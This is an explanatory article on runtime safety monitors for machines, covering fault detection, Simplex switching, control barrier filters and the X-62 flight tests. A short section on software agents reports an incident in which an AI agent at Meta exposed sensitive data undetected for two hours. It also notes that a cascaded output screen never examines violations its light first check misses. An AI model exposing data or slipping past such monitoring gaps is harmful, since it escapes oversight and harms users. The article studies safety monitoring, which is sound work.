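A model can stand in for an extra sensor. Suppose the delivery robot measures its speed with a wheel sensor, estimates it from camera images, and also predicts it from the power going to the motor. The robot can then compare these values in pairs, and the pattern of large and small residuals shows where the fault is:

| Faulty part | Wheel sensor against camera | Wheel sensor against motor model | Camera against motor model |
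|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor | Large | Large | Small |
| Camera | Large | Small | Large |
| Motor | Small | Large | Large |

The size of the residual shows how severe the fault is. If the wheel sensor reads 0.3 metres per second below the other two values, it probably has an offset of that size. The table assumes a single fault, and a wrong motor model produces the same pattern as a weak motor.

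Residuals can also reveal faults that do not hurt performance. *Global Task-aware Fault Detection, Identification For On-Orbit Multi-Spacecraft Collaborative Inspection* (2025) simulated a group of spacecraft inspecting a target together. In one run, an actuator fault improved the group's results. The monitor still detected the fault because it compared the spacecraft's behaviour with what the plan predicted, rather than checking only for worse results.

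### A drifting sensor

Suppose the robot's wheel sensor slowly begins to read low. The controller holds the measured speed at 1.5 metres per second, so the true speed slowly rises. Ten times a second, the monitor subtracts the measured speed from the speed the motor model predicts. While the sensor is working correctly, this difference, called the residual, is random noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.05 metres per second. Once the drift begins, it adds 0.0005 metres per second to the residual every second.

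A fixed threshold of 4σ, or 0.20 metres per second, gives a false alarm about every 53 minutes if the noise is normally distributed and the readings are independent. The drift alone would take 400 seconds to reach the threshold, but drift and noise together usually cross it in just under two minutes. Lowering the threshold to 3σ cuts the typical delay to about 30 seconds, but false alarms then come about every 74 seconds.

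A *cumulative-sum test* adds up small deviations instead of judging each reading separately. After each residual $r_k$, it updates a running total:

$$S_k = \max\left(0,\; S_{k-1} + \frac{r_k}{\sigma} - 0.5\right).$$

Subtracting 0.5 pulls the total back towards zero while the sensor is healthy. Once the residuals average more than half a standard deviation, the total tends to climb. With an alarm limit of 8.5, this test also gives a false alarm about every 53 minutes, but it typically detects the drift after about 45 seconds.

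The fixed threshold is slightly better for sudden faults. If the sensor jumps by 0.30 metres per second, the threshold almost always catches the first bad reading, while the cumulative sum usually needs two. The cumulative sum is also much more sensitive to errors in the model. If the motor model overestimates the robot's speed by 1%, the residual averages 0.015 metres per second at full speed. The cumulative sum will then raise a false alarm about once a minute, and the fixed threshold about once every 15 minutes. Engineers can run both tests together, but they will then get false alarms from both.

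### How long the machine has

The time available after a fault runs from the moment the fault occurs to the earliest moment it could cause harm if nothing intervened. Car engineers call this the *fault tolerant time interval*. Everything the machine does about the fault has to fit inside it:

$$T_{detect} + T_{isolate} + T_{respond} < T_{harm}.$$

In the drifting-sensor example, the robot's stopping distance grows as its true speed rises. If the designers allowed a 5-centimetre margin, the drift uses it up after about 104 seconds. The cumulative-sum test typically raises an alarm almost a minute before then, while the 4σ threshold typically raises one about 13 seconds after the margin is gone.

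Other faults leave far less time. If a steering fault turns the robot towards a pedestrian one metre away, the robot will hit them in 0.67 seconds. Braking takes up part of that time, leaving only 0.29 seconds to detect the fault and apply the brakes. The robot has no time to find out which part of the steering failed, so it has to stop before diagnosing the fault.

Some faults stay hidden until the robot needs the part that has failed. A brake can fail on an empty pavement and do no harm until the robot next has to stop, perhaps hours later, when it may have less than a second to respond. Watching the sensors during normal driving will not reveal this fault, because the brake is idle. The robot has to apply the brake on purpose and check that it slows down.

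### A spacecraft that tests itself

Applying the brake to see whether it works is a simple form of *active* diagnosis, in which a machine chooses actions that will help reveal faults. Spacecraft have mostly relied on *passive* diagnosis, in which onboard software monitors normal operation, puts the spacecraft into a safe mode if something looks wrong, and leaves engineers on the ground to find the cause. This approach does not work if the spacecraft is about to hit something.

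*Online Tree-Based Planning for Active Spacecraft Fault Estimation and Collision Avoidance* (Ragan, Riviere and colleagues, 2024) presents s-FEAST, a planner that selects manoeuvres to reveal which actuator or sensor has failed while limiting the probability of a collision. Ragan's doctoral thesis, *Planning for an Uncertain Future* (2025), gives the full method and results.

The planner starts with a list of up to 40 possible faults. A thruster or sensor may be dead, weakened or biased, and several may fail at once. For each fault on the list, the software keeps a separate estimate of the spacecraft's position and motion, calculated as if that fault were the true one. After each manoeuvre, it compares the sensor readings $y$ with what each fault $\phi$ predicts and updates the probabilities:

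$$P_{new}(\phi) \propto P_{old}(\phi)\; p(y \mid \phi).$$

Suppose the spacecraft fires a thruster that should make it turn, and the orientation reading does not change. Either the thruster or the orientation sensor may have failed. Firing a different thruster can show which one failed, because a failed sensor will again show no turn.

s-FEAST compares manoeuvres using the sum of the squared fault probabilities, $R = \sum P(\phi)^2$, which measures how certain the diagnosis is. With 40 equally likely faults, $R$ is 0.025, and it rises to 1 when one fault is certain.

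The planner then simulates possible futures. Each simulation picks a fault and a position at random, weighted by the current probabilities. It tries a sequence of up to four manoeuvres, generates plausible sensor readings and updates the probabilities as if those readings were real. Later simulations mostly use sequences that have scored well, but some use sequences the planner has rarely tried. This method, called *Monte Carlo tree search*, can stop at any time and return the best manoeuvre found so far.

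At every simulated step, s-FEAST also checks that the spacecraft has at least a 90% probability of being in a safe position. It draws 100 positions from its estimates and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clearance from obstacles. With many samples, a step passes if

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2} \le 1 - 0.9,$$

which requires a mean clearance of about 3.2 standard deviations. If the uncertainty followed a normal distribution, 1.3 would be enough. The stricter rule holds for any distribution, which matters here because 40 possible faults can scatter the estimated positions in separate clusters. The planner pays for this by rejecting some manoeuvres that are in fact safe.

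A step that fails the check scores zero, and one that passes scores $0.8 + 0.2R$. A simulated future with four safe steps therefore scores at least 3.2, while one with an unsafe step scores at most 3, so no amount of information can make up for an unsafe step within a single future. But the scoring does not give safety strict priority, because the planner averages scores over many futures, and a plan that is usually safe and very informative can still beat one that is always safe but yields no information.

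### The comet test

The team tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats over a very flat floor on a cushion of air and steers with thrusters, much as a spacecraft does. They sent the robot, with both braking thrusters disabled, towards a model comet. It would have crashed within seconds if it had done nothing. To slow down, it had to turn round and use its other thrusters. The planner had 0.78 seconds for each decision, enough to simulate about 85 futures.

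The robot avoided the comet and the walls and identified the fault. It crashed when it used an earlier version of the planner, which chose actions to gain information without checking safety. It also crashed when it used a *control barrier function*, a method that picks commands to keep the next step safe. The function treated whichever fault looked most likely at the time as the real one, and its estimate of the fault was also wrong.

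The simulations give a better idea of how often the planner succeeds. Ragan ran 1,000 trials for each method, with four other methods for comparison. The control barrier function and *sequential convex programming*, which plans a safe path several steps ahead, both aimed for safety and took no action to gain information. A "greedy" method chose the safe action that would reveal most at the next step, and another method chose at random. In the hardest trials, the spacecraft began 10 metres from an obstacle and approached it at 1 metre per second. These percentages of trials stayed safe for all 15 steps:

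| Method | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters 80% weaker, forward thrusters stuck slightly on |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Greedy | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Sequential convex programming | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Control barrier function | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulated futures | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| s-FEAST, 200 simulated futures | 77.8% | 84.9% |

The control barrier function did worse even though Ragan allowed it commands up to 20 times stronger than s-FEAST's. In an easier scenario, where the spacecraft started at rest, the two safety methods identified the fault in only about 20% of trials because they hardly moved the spacecraft until danger was close. The random and greedy methods found the fault about as well as s-FEAST but kept the spacecraft safe in only about 17% of trials.

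Even so, with roughly the computing time available on the real robot, s-FEAST failed to stay safe in more than a third of the trials with dead braking thrusters. The 90% safety requirement applies to each step separately. If every step carried the full 10% risk allowed and the risks were independent, a spacecraft would stay safe through 15 steps only 21% of the time.

The trials also favoured the planner because the true fault was always on its list. Ragan says the method is limited by its need for a list of faults in advance and an accurate model. On the real robot, the team had to correct the model for leftover friction before the planner worked reliably. Ragan intends the method for faults that leave minutes for diagnosis. When only seconds remain, switching to a complete backup system may be better. But backups make a spacecraft heavier and more expensive, which Caltech gives as a reason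 for developing s-FEAST.

Another simulation supports active diagnosis. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) compared active and passive methods on a model of a Mars satellite, with 500 random trials per setting. The active method made fewer wrong identifications and took less time. Errors of up to 10% in the assumed fault parameters made little difference.

### When nothing is broken

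A learned perception system can fail while every component works as its designers intended. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested simulated cars in 54 driving scenarios. All 54 runs ended safely when the controller received the true positions of everything around it, but only 9 did when it relied on a learned perception system. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

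The researchers then added a correction based on past data about which true situations could have produced each perception output. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. In the remaining 12, the perception system made errors outside the range expected from that data.

Methods for detecting ordinary faults do not transfer easily to camera-based perception. A wheel sensor can fail in only a few ways, and engineers can use physics to predict its readings, but no equation predicts what a camera image of a street should contain. If a network misses a pedestrian, its output looks the same as it would for an empty road, so a range check does not detect the error.

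Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort the available monitors by what they check. They illustrate each with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An *operating-conditions* monitor checks whether the aircraft is where the designers meant the network to work. It uses position and orientation from other sensors.
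- An *unfamiliar-input* monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and flags extreme values.
- A *model-error* monitor looks inside the network and checks whether its internal signals resemble those that accompanied correct detections in training.

An unfamiliar-input monitor can give false alarms and miss errors however well it measures unfamiliarity, because a network may correctly find a runway in unusually bright light and miss one in an ordinary image. Dario and colleagues argue that engineers should judge model-error monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs and by how many good outputs they reject.

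By that standard, current monitors are weak. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to detect when a lidar system (which maps its surroundings with laser pulses) misses a road user in the 50 metres ahead of a car. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal signals over four successive frames. They tested it on 6,019 frames, and the detector had missed at least one road user in 918 of them.

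To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the good frames. It would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, or more than one false alarm per second of driving. If it caught only half the misses, it would still flag 24% of the good frames. Using several frames helped, since a version that used only one at a time flagged 82% of the good frames at the 95% setting. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal and do not suggest relying on it alone.

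The detector's own confidence did worse than random guessing at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because those frames tend to be crowded. In a crowded frame, the detector is usually very sure of at least one object, even when it misses another.

Some monitors use information from outside the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a large general-purpose vision model to predict when a detector will miss people, including when the detector's internal signals look normal. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the outputs of different perception models and treats disagreement as a sign of error, while a second monitor looks for unfamiliar scenes. In a first test, both monitors detected the kinds of problem they were built for, but the test did not measure error rates or include the switch to a fallback system. Two related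 designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, check learned perception against a simpler obstacle detector that engineers can verify.

Disagreement between models is useful only if they make different mistakes, because two models with the same weakness would both be wrong and still agree. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) compared two networks for the runway-steering task. One was slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line, and the other made large errors when the aircraft was far to the opposite side. Because the researchers had mapped these weaknesses in advance, their monitor could switch to whichever network was more reliable at the aircraft's current position.

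### Software agents

AI agents that take digital actions, such as sending emails or moving money, can also fail while all their software is running normally. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposes setting how closely to monitor an agent based on the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that remembers past sessions and chooses its own tools needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

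The case for real-time checks is strongest when an action is both high-stakes and irreversible, such as a large payment. High-stakes actions include handling sensitive personal data, changing critical code and performing tasks that affect someone's health, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible, while actions in an isolated test environment are reversible.

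Whether an action can be undone determines when the check has to happen. If an agent edits a document and the old version survives, a monitor can find a mistake an hour later and restore the old version. Sending a confidential file to a stranger can't be undone, so the check has to run before the message goes out. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because actions that are harmless individually can add up to a failure.

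These categories guide judgement but do not specify how many errors a monitor may miss. They matter more as agents gain power to act. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also describe a March 2026 incident in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data, and nobody caught it for two hours.

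Checking every step thoroughly is expensive, so Srikumar and Nguyen recommend concentrating on the riskiest uses. They cite the AI company Anthropic, which screens its models' outputs for violations of its rules. This once added 23% to the computing cost. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full analysis only on what the light check flags. However, the full analysis never examines violations that the light check misses.

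## How does a safety monitor take control from the task?

Once a safety monitor detects a danger, the machine must change the command that reaches the motors. It can switch to a backup controller, pass the task controller's command through a safety filter, or blend the task controller's command with the backup's.

### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers call the switching design *Simplex*. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the machine repeats the same steps at every control update:

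1. The task controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state this command would lead to one step later.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, a switch passes the task's command to the motors. If not, the switch passes the backup's command.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 2.25 metres, so a backup that only brakes has to start at least 3.25 metres from the wall. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the robot covers 0.3 metres between checks. At 3.6 metres, the monitor predicts a position of 3.3 metres, where braking would still work, so the robot drives on. At 3.3 metres, it predicts 3.0 metres, which is too close,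 and the switch applies the brakes. The robot stops 1.05 metres from the wall. If it had braked one step later, it would have stopped at 0.75 metres, inside the 1-metre limit.

The states from which braking still works form an *invariant* safe set. If the machine is inside the set and the backup is in control, the machine stays inside for all future time. For this robot, the set contains every combination of distance *d* and speed *v* for which

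$$d - 1 \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the robot is still inside this set and the backup can succeed, because waiting until the robot breaks the 1-metre rule would always be too late.

Engineers often cannot work out the safe set for an aircraft in advance because it has many variables that affect each other. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that the simulated machine breaks no rule on the way and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup doesn't have to find a new safe manoeuvre every time, because the machine can carry out the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network can generate the manoeuvres, as long as the check is sound.

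Safety in a Simplex design therefore depends on the monitor, the switch, the sensors, the model and at least one working backup manoeuvre, so the task controller can be wrong without making the machine unsafe.

The main drawback of a switch is that it changes control abruptly. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the machine may keep switching between controllers, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A *latched* switch prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a release condition is met. For example, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a clear course.

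### Changing the command as little as possible

Before a safety filter can adjust a command, it has to work out which commands are safe. Many filters do this with a *control barrier function*, written $h$. This is a number calculated from the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

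$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where the gain $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin $h$ may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may shrink. At zero it may not shrink at all. A machine that always satisfies the condition keeps a margin of at least $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero.

For the warehouse robot, let $h = d - 1$, the distance left before it breaks the 1-metre rule. Assume for now that the robot can change its speed instantly. The margin shrinks at the speed of approach, so $dh/dt = -v$ and the condition becomes

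$$v \le \gamma(d - 1).$$

With a gain of 1 per second and a task controller that keeps requesting 3 metres per second, the filter gives these results:

| Distance to wall | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 4 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot begins to slow 4 metres from the wall. It is 2.1 metres away after one second, and 1.15 metres away and barely moving after three. The Simplex robot kept full speed until 3.3 metres and then braked as hard as it could. A higher gain makes the filter behave more like Simplex. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot would start to slow at 2.5 metres.

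The task controller can still command any motion that satisfies the condition. If it commands the robot to reverse, the filter changes nothing. If the robot is 3 metres from the wall and the controller commands 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

This kind of filter doesn't need a backup controller, but engineers must trust the barrier function, the model, the sensors and the program that finds the closest safe command. They must also show that every state in the safe set has at least one safe command. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large set with this property the method's key challenge.

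### What limited braking and delay change

Real robots cannot change speed instantly. At 4 metres, the filter requires the warehouse robot to slow at 3 metres per second squared, but its brakes can slow it at only 2. The robot therefore exceeds the filter's speed limit from 4 metres until about 2 metres from the wall, where its speed has fallen to 1 metre per second. It still has enough room to stop. A robot travelling at 5 metres per second would hit the wall at about 1 metre per second, because the filter would first intervene at 6 metres and the robot needs 6.25 metres to stop.

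The remedy is to include the stopping distance in the barrier function:

$$h = d - 1 - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The filter now limits the robot's acceleration $u$, which is negative when the robot brakes. For a robot moving towards the wall, the barrier condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With a gain of 1 per second, a robot moving at 3 metres per second must not speed up once it is 6.25 metres from the wall. If it is still moving at that speed at 4.75 metres, it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, and at 3.25 metres it must brake fully. Inside the safe set, the condition never requires more braking than the robot can produce.

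Delay further reduces the time available. If a command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes, the robot covers another 0.9 metres at full speed, and the last safe point to send the command moves from 3.25 to 4.15 metres. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a filter cannot change commands already on their way to the motors. It has to predict where the machine will be when a new command takes effect, and the safety guarantee holds only if the commands already sent are safe. If the prediction is too inaccurate, the paper's method guarantees only that the machine stays within an enlarged version of the safe set, so the robot might come closer than 1 metre, by an amount that grows with the prediction error.

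### Blending two commands in a fighter jet

Blending keeps the backup controller of a Simplex design but brings it in gradually. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to try out flight software. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

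Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. It turns the aircraft away from a *geofence*, the boundary of airspace it may not enter, without taking it through an altitude limit. Guardrails then calculates a single safety margin:

$$m = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le s \le T} h(x_s),\; h_b(x_T)\right\}.$$

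Here $x_s$ is the aircraft's simulated state $s$ seconds into the turn, and $h$ measures how far that state is from the nearest limit. The second term, $h_b$, checks that the aircraft has completed the turn after $T$ seconds. If $m$ is positive, the aircraft could begin the turn now and stay within every limit. The *backup-set method* uses a simulated manoeuvre in this way to define a large safe set.

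The margin determines how much authority the pilot keeps:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{pilot} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, m)}.$$

The blending parameter $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the margin $m$ is large, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 as $m$ falls to zero, which gives the backup full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the handover happens. If $\beta$ is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3 and half of it at a margin of 0.7.

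Blending can produce bad commands partway through the handover. For example, an equal mix of a hard left turn and a hard right turn sends the aircraft straight ahead, perhaps towards the fence. The mathematical guarantee still holds because the margin shrinks as the aircraft approaches the fence. The smaller margin gives the backup more authority, and the backup has full control by the time the margin reaches zero.

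Guardrails only has to simulate the turn. A conventional barrier filter could use the same safe set, but it would also have to calculate how small changes in the aircraft's current state would alter the simulated turn, which takes a lot of computation for a model with eight variables.

The team ran fourteen test scenarios in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot flew every test and deliberately tried to break the limits:

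| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard, requesting far more than 4 g | Commands stayed within the limits; the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but oscillated mildly |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside the restricted area |
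| Geofence and altitude floor | Dived gently so as to reach both together | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft respected the fence and altitude limits, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes. The overshoots are small, but they show how a proof can fail to match the aircraft. Guardrails limited the load by capping the commanded g. That is enough in the team's model, where the actual load approaches the command smoothly and never passes it. The real actuators behave in a more complicated way, and the load went past the limit. The team says a lower cap or a better actuator model would fix this.

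When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, $\lambda$ rose and fell, and the aircraft bounced as control passed back and forth. A more aggressive blending function would reduce the bouncing, but the team chose not to use one because it would take more control from the pilot near the limit. Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

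Other limitations come from the simple model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the paper suggests adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The system also did not avoid other aircraft.

These tests are strong evidence that the method can run on a real jet and withstand a hostile operator. They are weaker evidence of how often it would fail in service, because fourteen planned scenarios cover few conditions. The team also presents Guardrails as a way to supervise AI pilots, but no AI flew in these tests. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, and so has a commercial interest in the method.

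### Guarding against missed obstacles

A filter cannot keep a car away from an obstacle that its sensors or software have missed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports, including the Uber crash in Tempe. In each, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

The design adds a second, simpler obstacle detector. It measures how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, but doesn't classify it, because a car doesn't need to know what an obstacle is to avoid hitting it. The detector uses lidar and an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering. In each vertical column of laser measurements, the algorithm starts at the ground and calculates the slope from one point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks an obstacle.

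Because the method is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. This minimum height increases roughly linearly with distance. Nobody can yet derive a comparable limit for a neural network that detects objects in traffic.

While the car drives, the safety layer compares its own obstacles with those the neural network has found. If the network has missed one, the safety layer checks whether the car could collide with it within the time the car needs to stop. If so, it brakes. The car must also stay below a speed at which it can stop within the guaranteed detection distance $D$. With deceleration $a$ and computing delay $L$, that speed is

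$$v_{max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

In the team's simulation, the speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. This corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres for an obstacle the height of a saloon car's rear, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. The team assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds but measured up to 48 milliseconds for the two parts of the safety layer together, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

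The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset that the driverless-car company Waymo recorded on real roads. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. They attributed 153 of these cases to inaccurate labels and the other ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two pieces. This is encouraging, but the zero-miss result depends on the researchers' own judgement in those 163 cases, and the test didn't cover bad weather. They estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100.

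They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stationary vehicle from the network's output. The car then did as well as one that braked fully from the first moment when it was below the speed limit, but crashed more often than that ideal when it was above the limit.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It applies to the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not to the later steps that group points and remove noise. The safety layer can only brake, and it stops intervening once the network detects the obstacle. For example, if a deer jumps into the road and the network detects it, the safety layer will not prevent the car from hitting the deer, because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash and the safety layer cannot judge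 which is better.

### Letting the two layers cooperate

Perception Simplex can also stop the car unnecessarily, because it has no lane information and may treat a vehicle parked beside the car's lane as one in its path. The neural network has this information, but it is unverified, and safety standards traditionally forbid a trusted safety layer from relying on unverified software. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synergistic Simplex* that an exception is justified under certain conditions.

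In this system, the safety layer uses the network's lane estimates to choose a response. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those further away. The safety layer may use the lane estimates because the obstacle detector and the lane detector don't use each other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane information is still correct and the car still brakes when it should. The safety layer must not use the output of any earlier stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and the check on it.

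The risk increases if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error has a 30% chance of causing a failure by itself, a missed obstacle has a 90% chance of causing one if nothing intervenes, and a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. Under the paper's equations, a car with both faults fails 30% of the time with Perception Simplex, about 62% with Synergistic Simplex and 93% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, and that neither design guarantees safety in that case.

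That reply is reasonable if the two failures rarely coincide. In their experiment, however, a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera images and lidar readings. Glare or an unfamiliar road could impair both kinds of detection at once, and the rule about earlier stages does not exclude this common-cause failure.

The team tested the lane link in the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design in each situation. They made the network behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed every time with the network alone and stopped every time with either safety design. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car never crashed, but it completed one route in ten with Perception Simplex, which kept stopping it, and seven in ten with Synergistic Simplex.

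The safety layer can also send information to the task controller. When a proposed command is unsafe, the safety layer first reports the missed obstacle and requests a new command. It checks the new command and brakes if that is also unsafe. Every command that reaches the motors has therefore either passed the check or come from the safety layer. In a second simulator, nuPlan, the car finished 29 of the 39 runs that had an obstacle in its lane, because the planner often changed lanes before braking became necessary.

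The researchers have not tested both links together, since the network in the CARLA tests could not accept outside constraints. Requesting a second attempt from the planner is safer than using the network's lanes, because the safety layer still relies only on its own information. Using the lanes gives up some protection but reduces needless stops.

### What the guarantees assume

The first assumption is that the model is correct. If the model leaves out worn brakes, for example, the monitor will switch to the backup too late. Engineers can allow for errors of a known size by requiring a command to be safe under every disturbance within a stated range. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) tests such a filter on a model of a two-wheeled balancing robot. The filter found a safe command in all 16 extreme combinations of the modelled errors, although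 in one test the range of safe torques narrowed to 0.007 newton metres, with motors limited to 1.18 newton metres. In a harsher test outside the modelled range, the filter reached a point where no safe command existed.

Sensing errors use up the margin in a similar way. If the robot overestimates its distance from the wall by 0.2 metres, it stops 0.2 metres too close. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tightens the safety conditions by the largest possible estimation error, so that the machine is safe wherever it is within that range. This requires a reliable upper limit on the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that when measurement errors exceed a certain threshold, a filter can still provide a guarantee, but only for an enlarged safe set. Failing to detect a pedestrian is too large an error for a modest enlargement to cover.

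The system must also be able to carry out the backup action. The VISTA's turn assumes that the aircraft is upright when the turn begins, and Perception Simplex assumes that the brakes work. Similarly, a filter that relies on the barrier condition needs a safe command to exist at all times. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter doesn't find one.

A safety monitor's guarantee covers only the limits that its designers wrote down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a simulated car with faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs. When the monitor also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission, the figure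 rose to 73%.

As more limits are added, they may conflict. In one VISTA test, the jet banked to 75 degrees beside the geofence. Holding altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. If avoiding the fence had required a steeper turn, the aircraft would have had to exceed the g limit, lose altitude or cross the fence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that has a separate monitor for each danger and responds to the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, the system may let it cross the fence to avoid the ground. A single integrated monitor could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. If no such manoeuvre exists, the designers still have to decide which limit the aircraft should break.

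## Can safety be ranked first in the agent's own objectives?

The monitors and filters described so far restrain a task controller from outside without changing its goals. Designers can also write safety into the goals, so that the controller chooses safe actions without intervention. The three main ways to do this can each lead the controller to a different action in the same situation.

### One choice, three answers

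Suppose a delivery robot has these options for its next trip, with the reward measuring how useful each one is:

| Option | Reward | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 0.001 |
| Slow route | 8 | 0.0001 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

A *weighted sum* subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward. If $R$ is the reward, $p$ the collision probability and $\lambda$ the penalty for a collision, the robot picks the option with the highest value of

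$$R - \lambda p.$$

The fast route scores $10 - 0.001\lambda$ and the slow route scores $8 - 0.0001\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. The robot takes the fast route if the penalty is below 2 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,222. It takes the slow route if the penalty is between that value and 80,000, and parks if the penalty is higher.

Under a *limit on risk*, the robot rules out every option whose risk is above a fixed probability, then picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. A limit of 0.0005 rules out the fast route, so the robot takes the slow one.

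Strict priority compares the collision probabilities first and uses the reward only to break ties. The robot stays parked.

With a penalty of 10,000, the weighted sum selects the slow route. If an urgent order raises the reward for the fast route to 30, the same formula selects the fast route, because 30 − 10 is more than 8 − 1. The limit and strict priority still give their original answers. Anyone who uses a weighted sum therefore accepts that a large enough reward can justify any given risk.

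### Does strict priority leave the robot parked?

A common objection to giving safety strict priority is that it stops the machine from acting, and in this example it does. The robot would stay parked even if the slow route carried a one-in-a-billion risk.

But strict priority for safety keeps a robot still only when standing still is the safest option. For example, if the robot has stopped on a railway crossing and has a 0.0002 chance of being hit by a train, it will drive away by the slow route.

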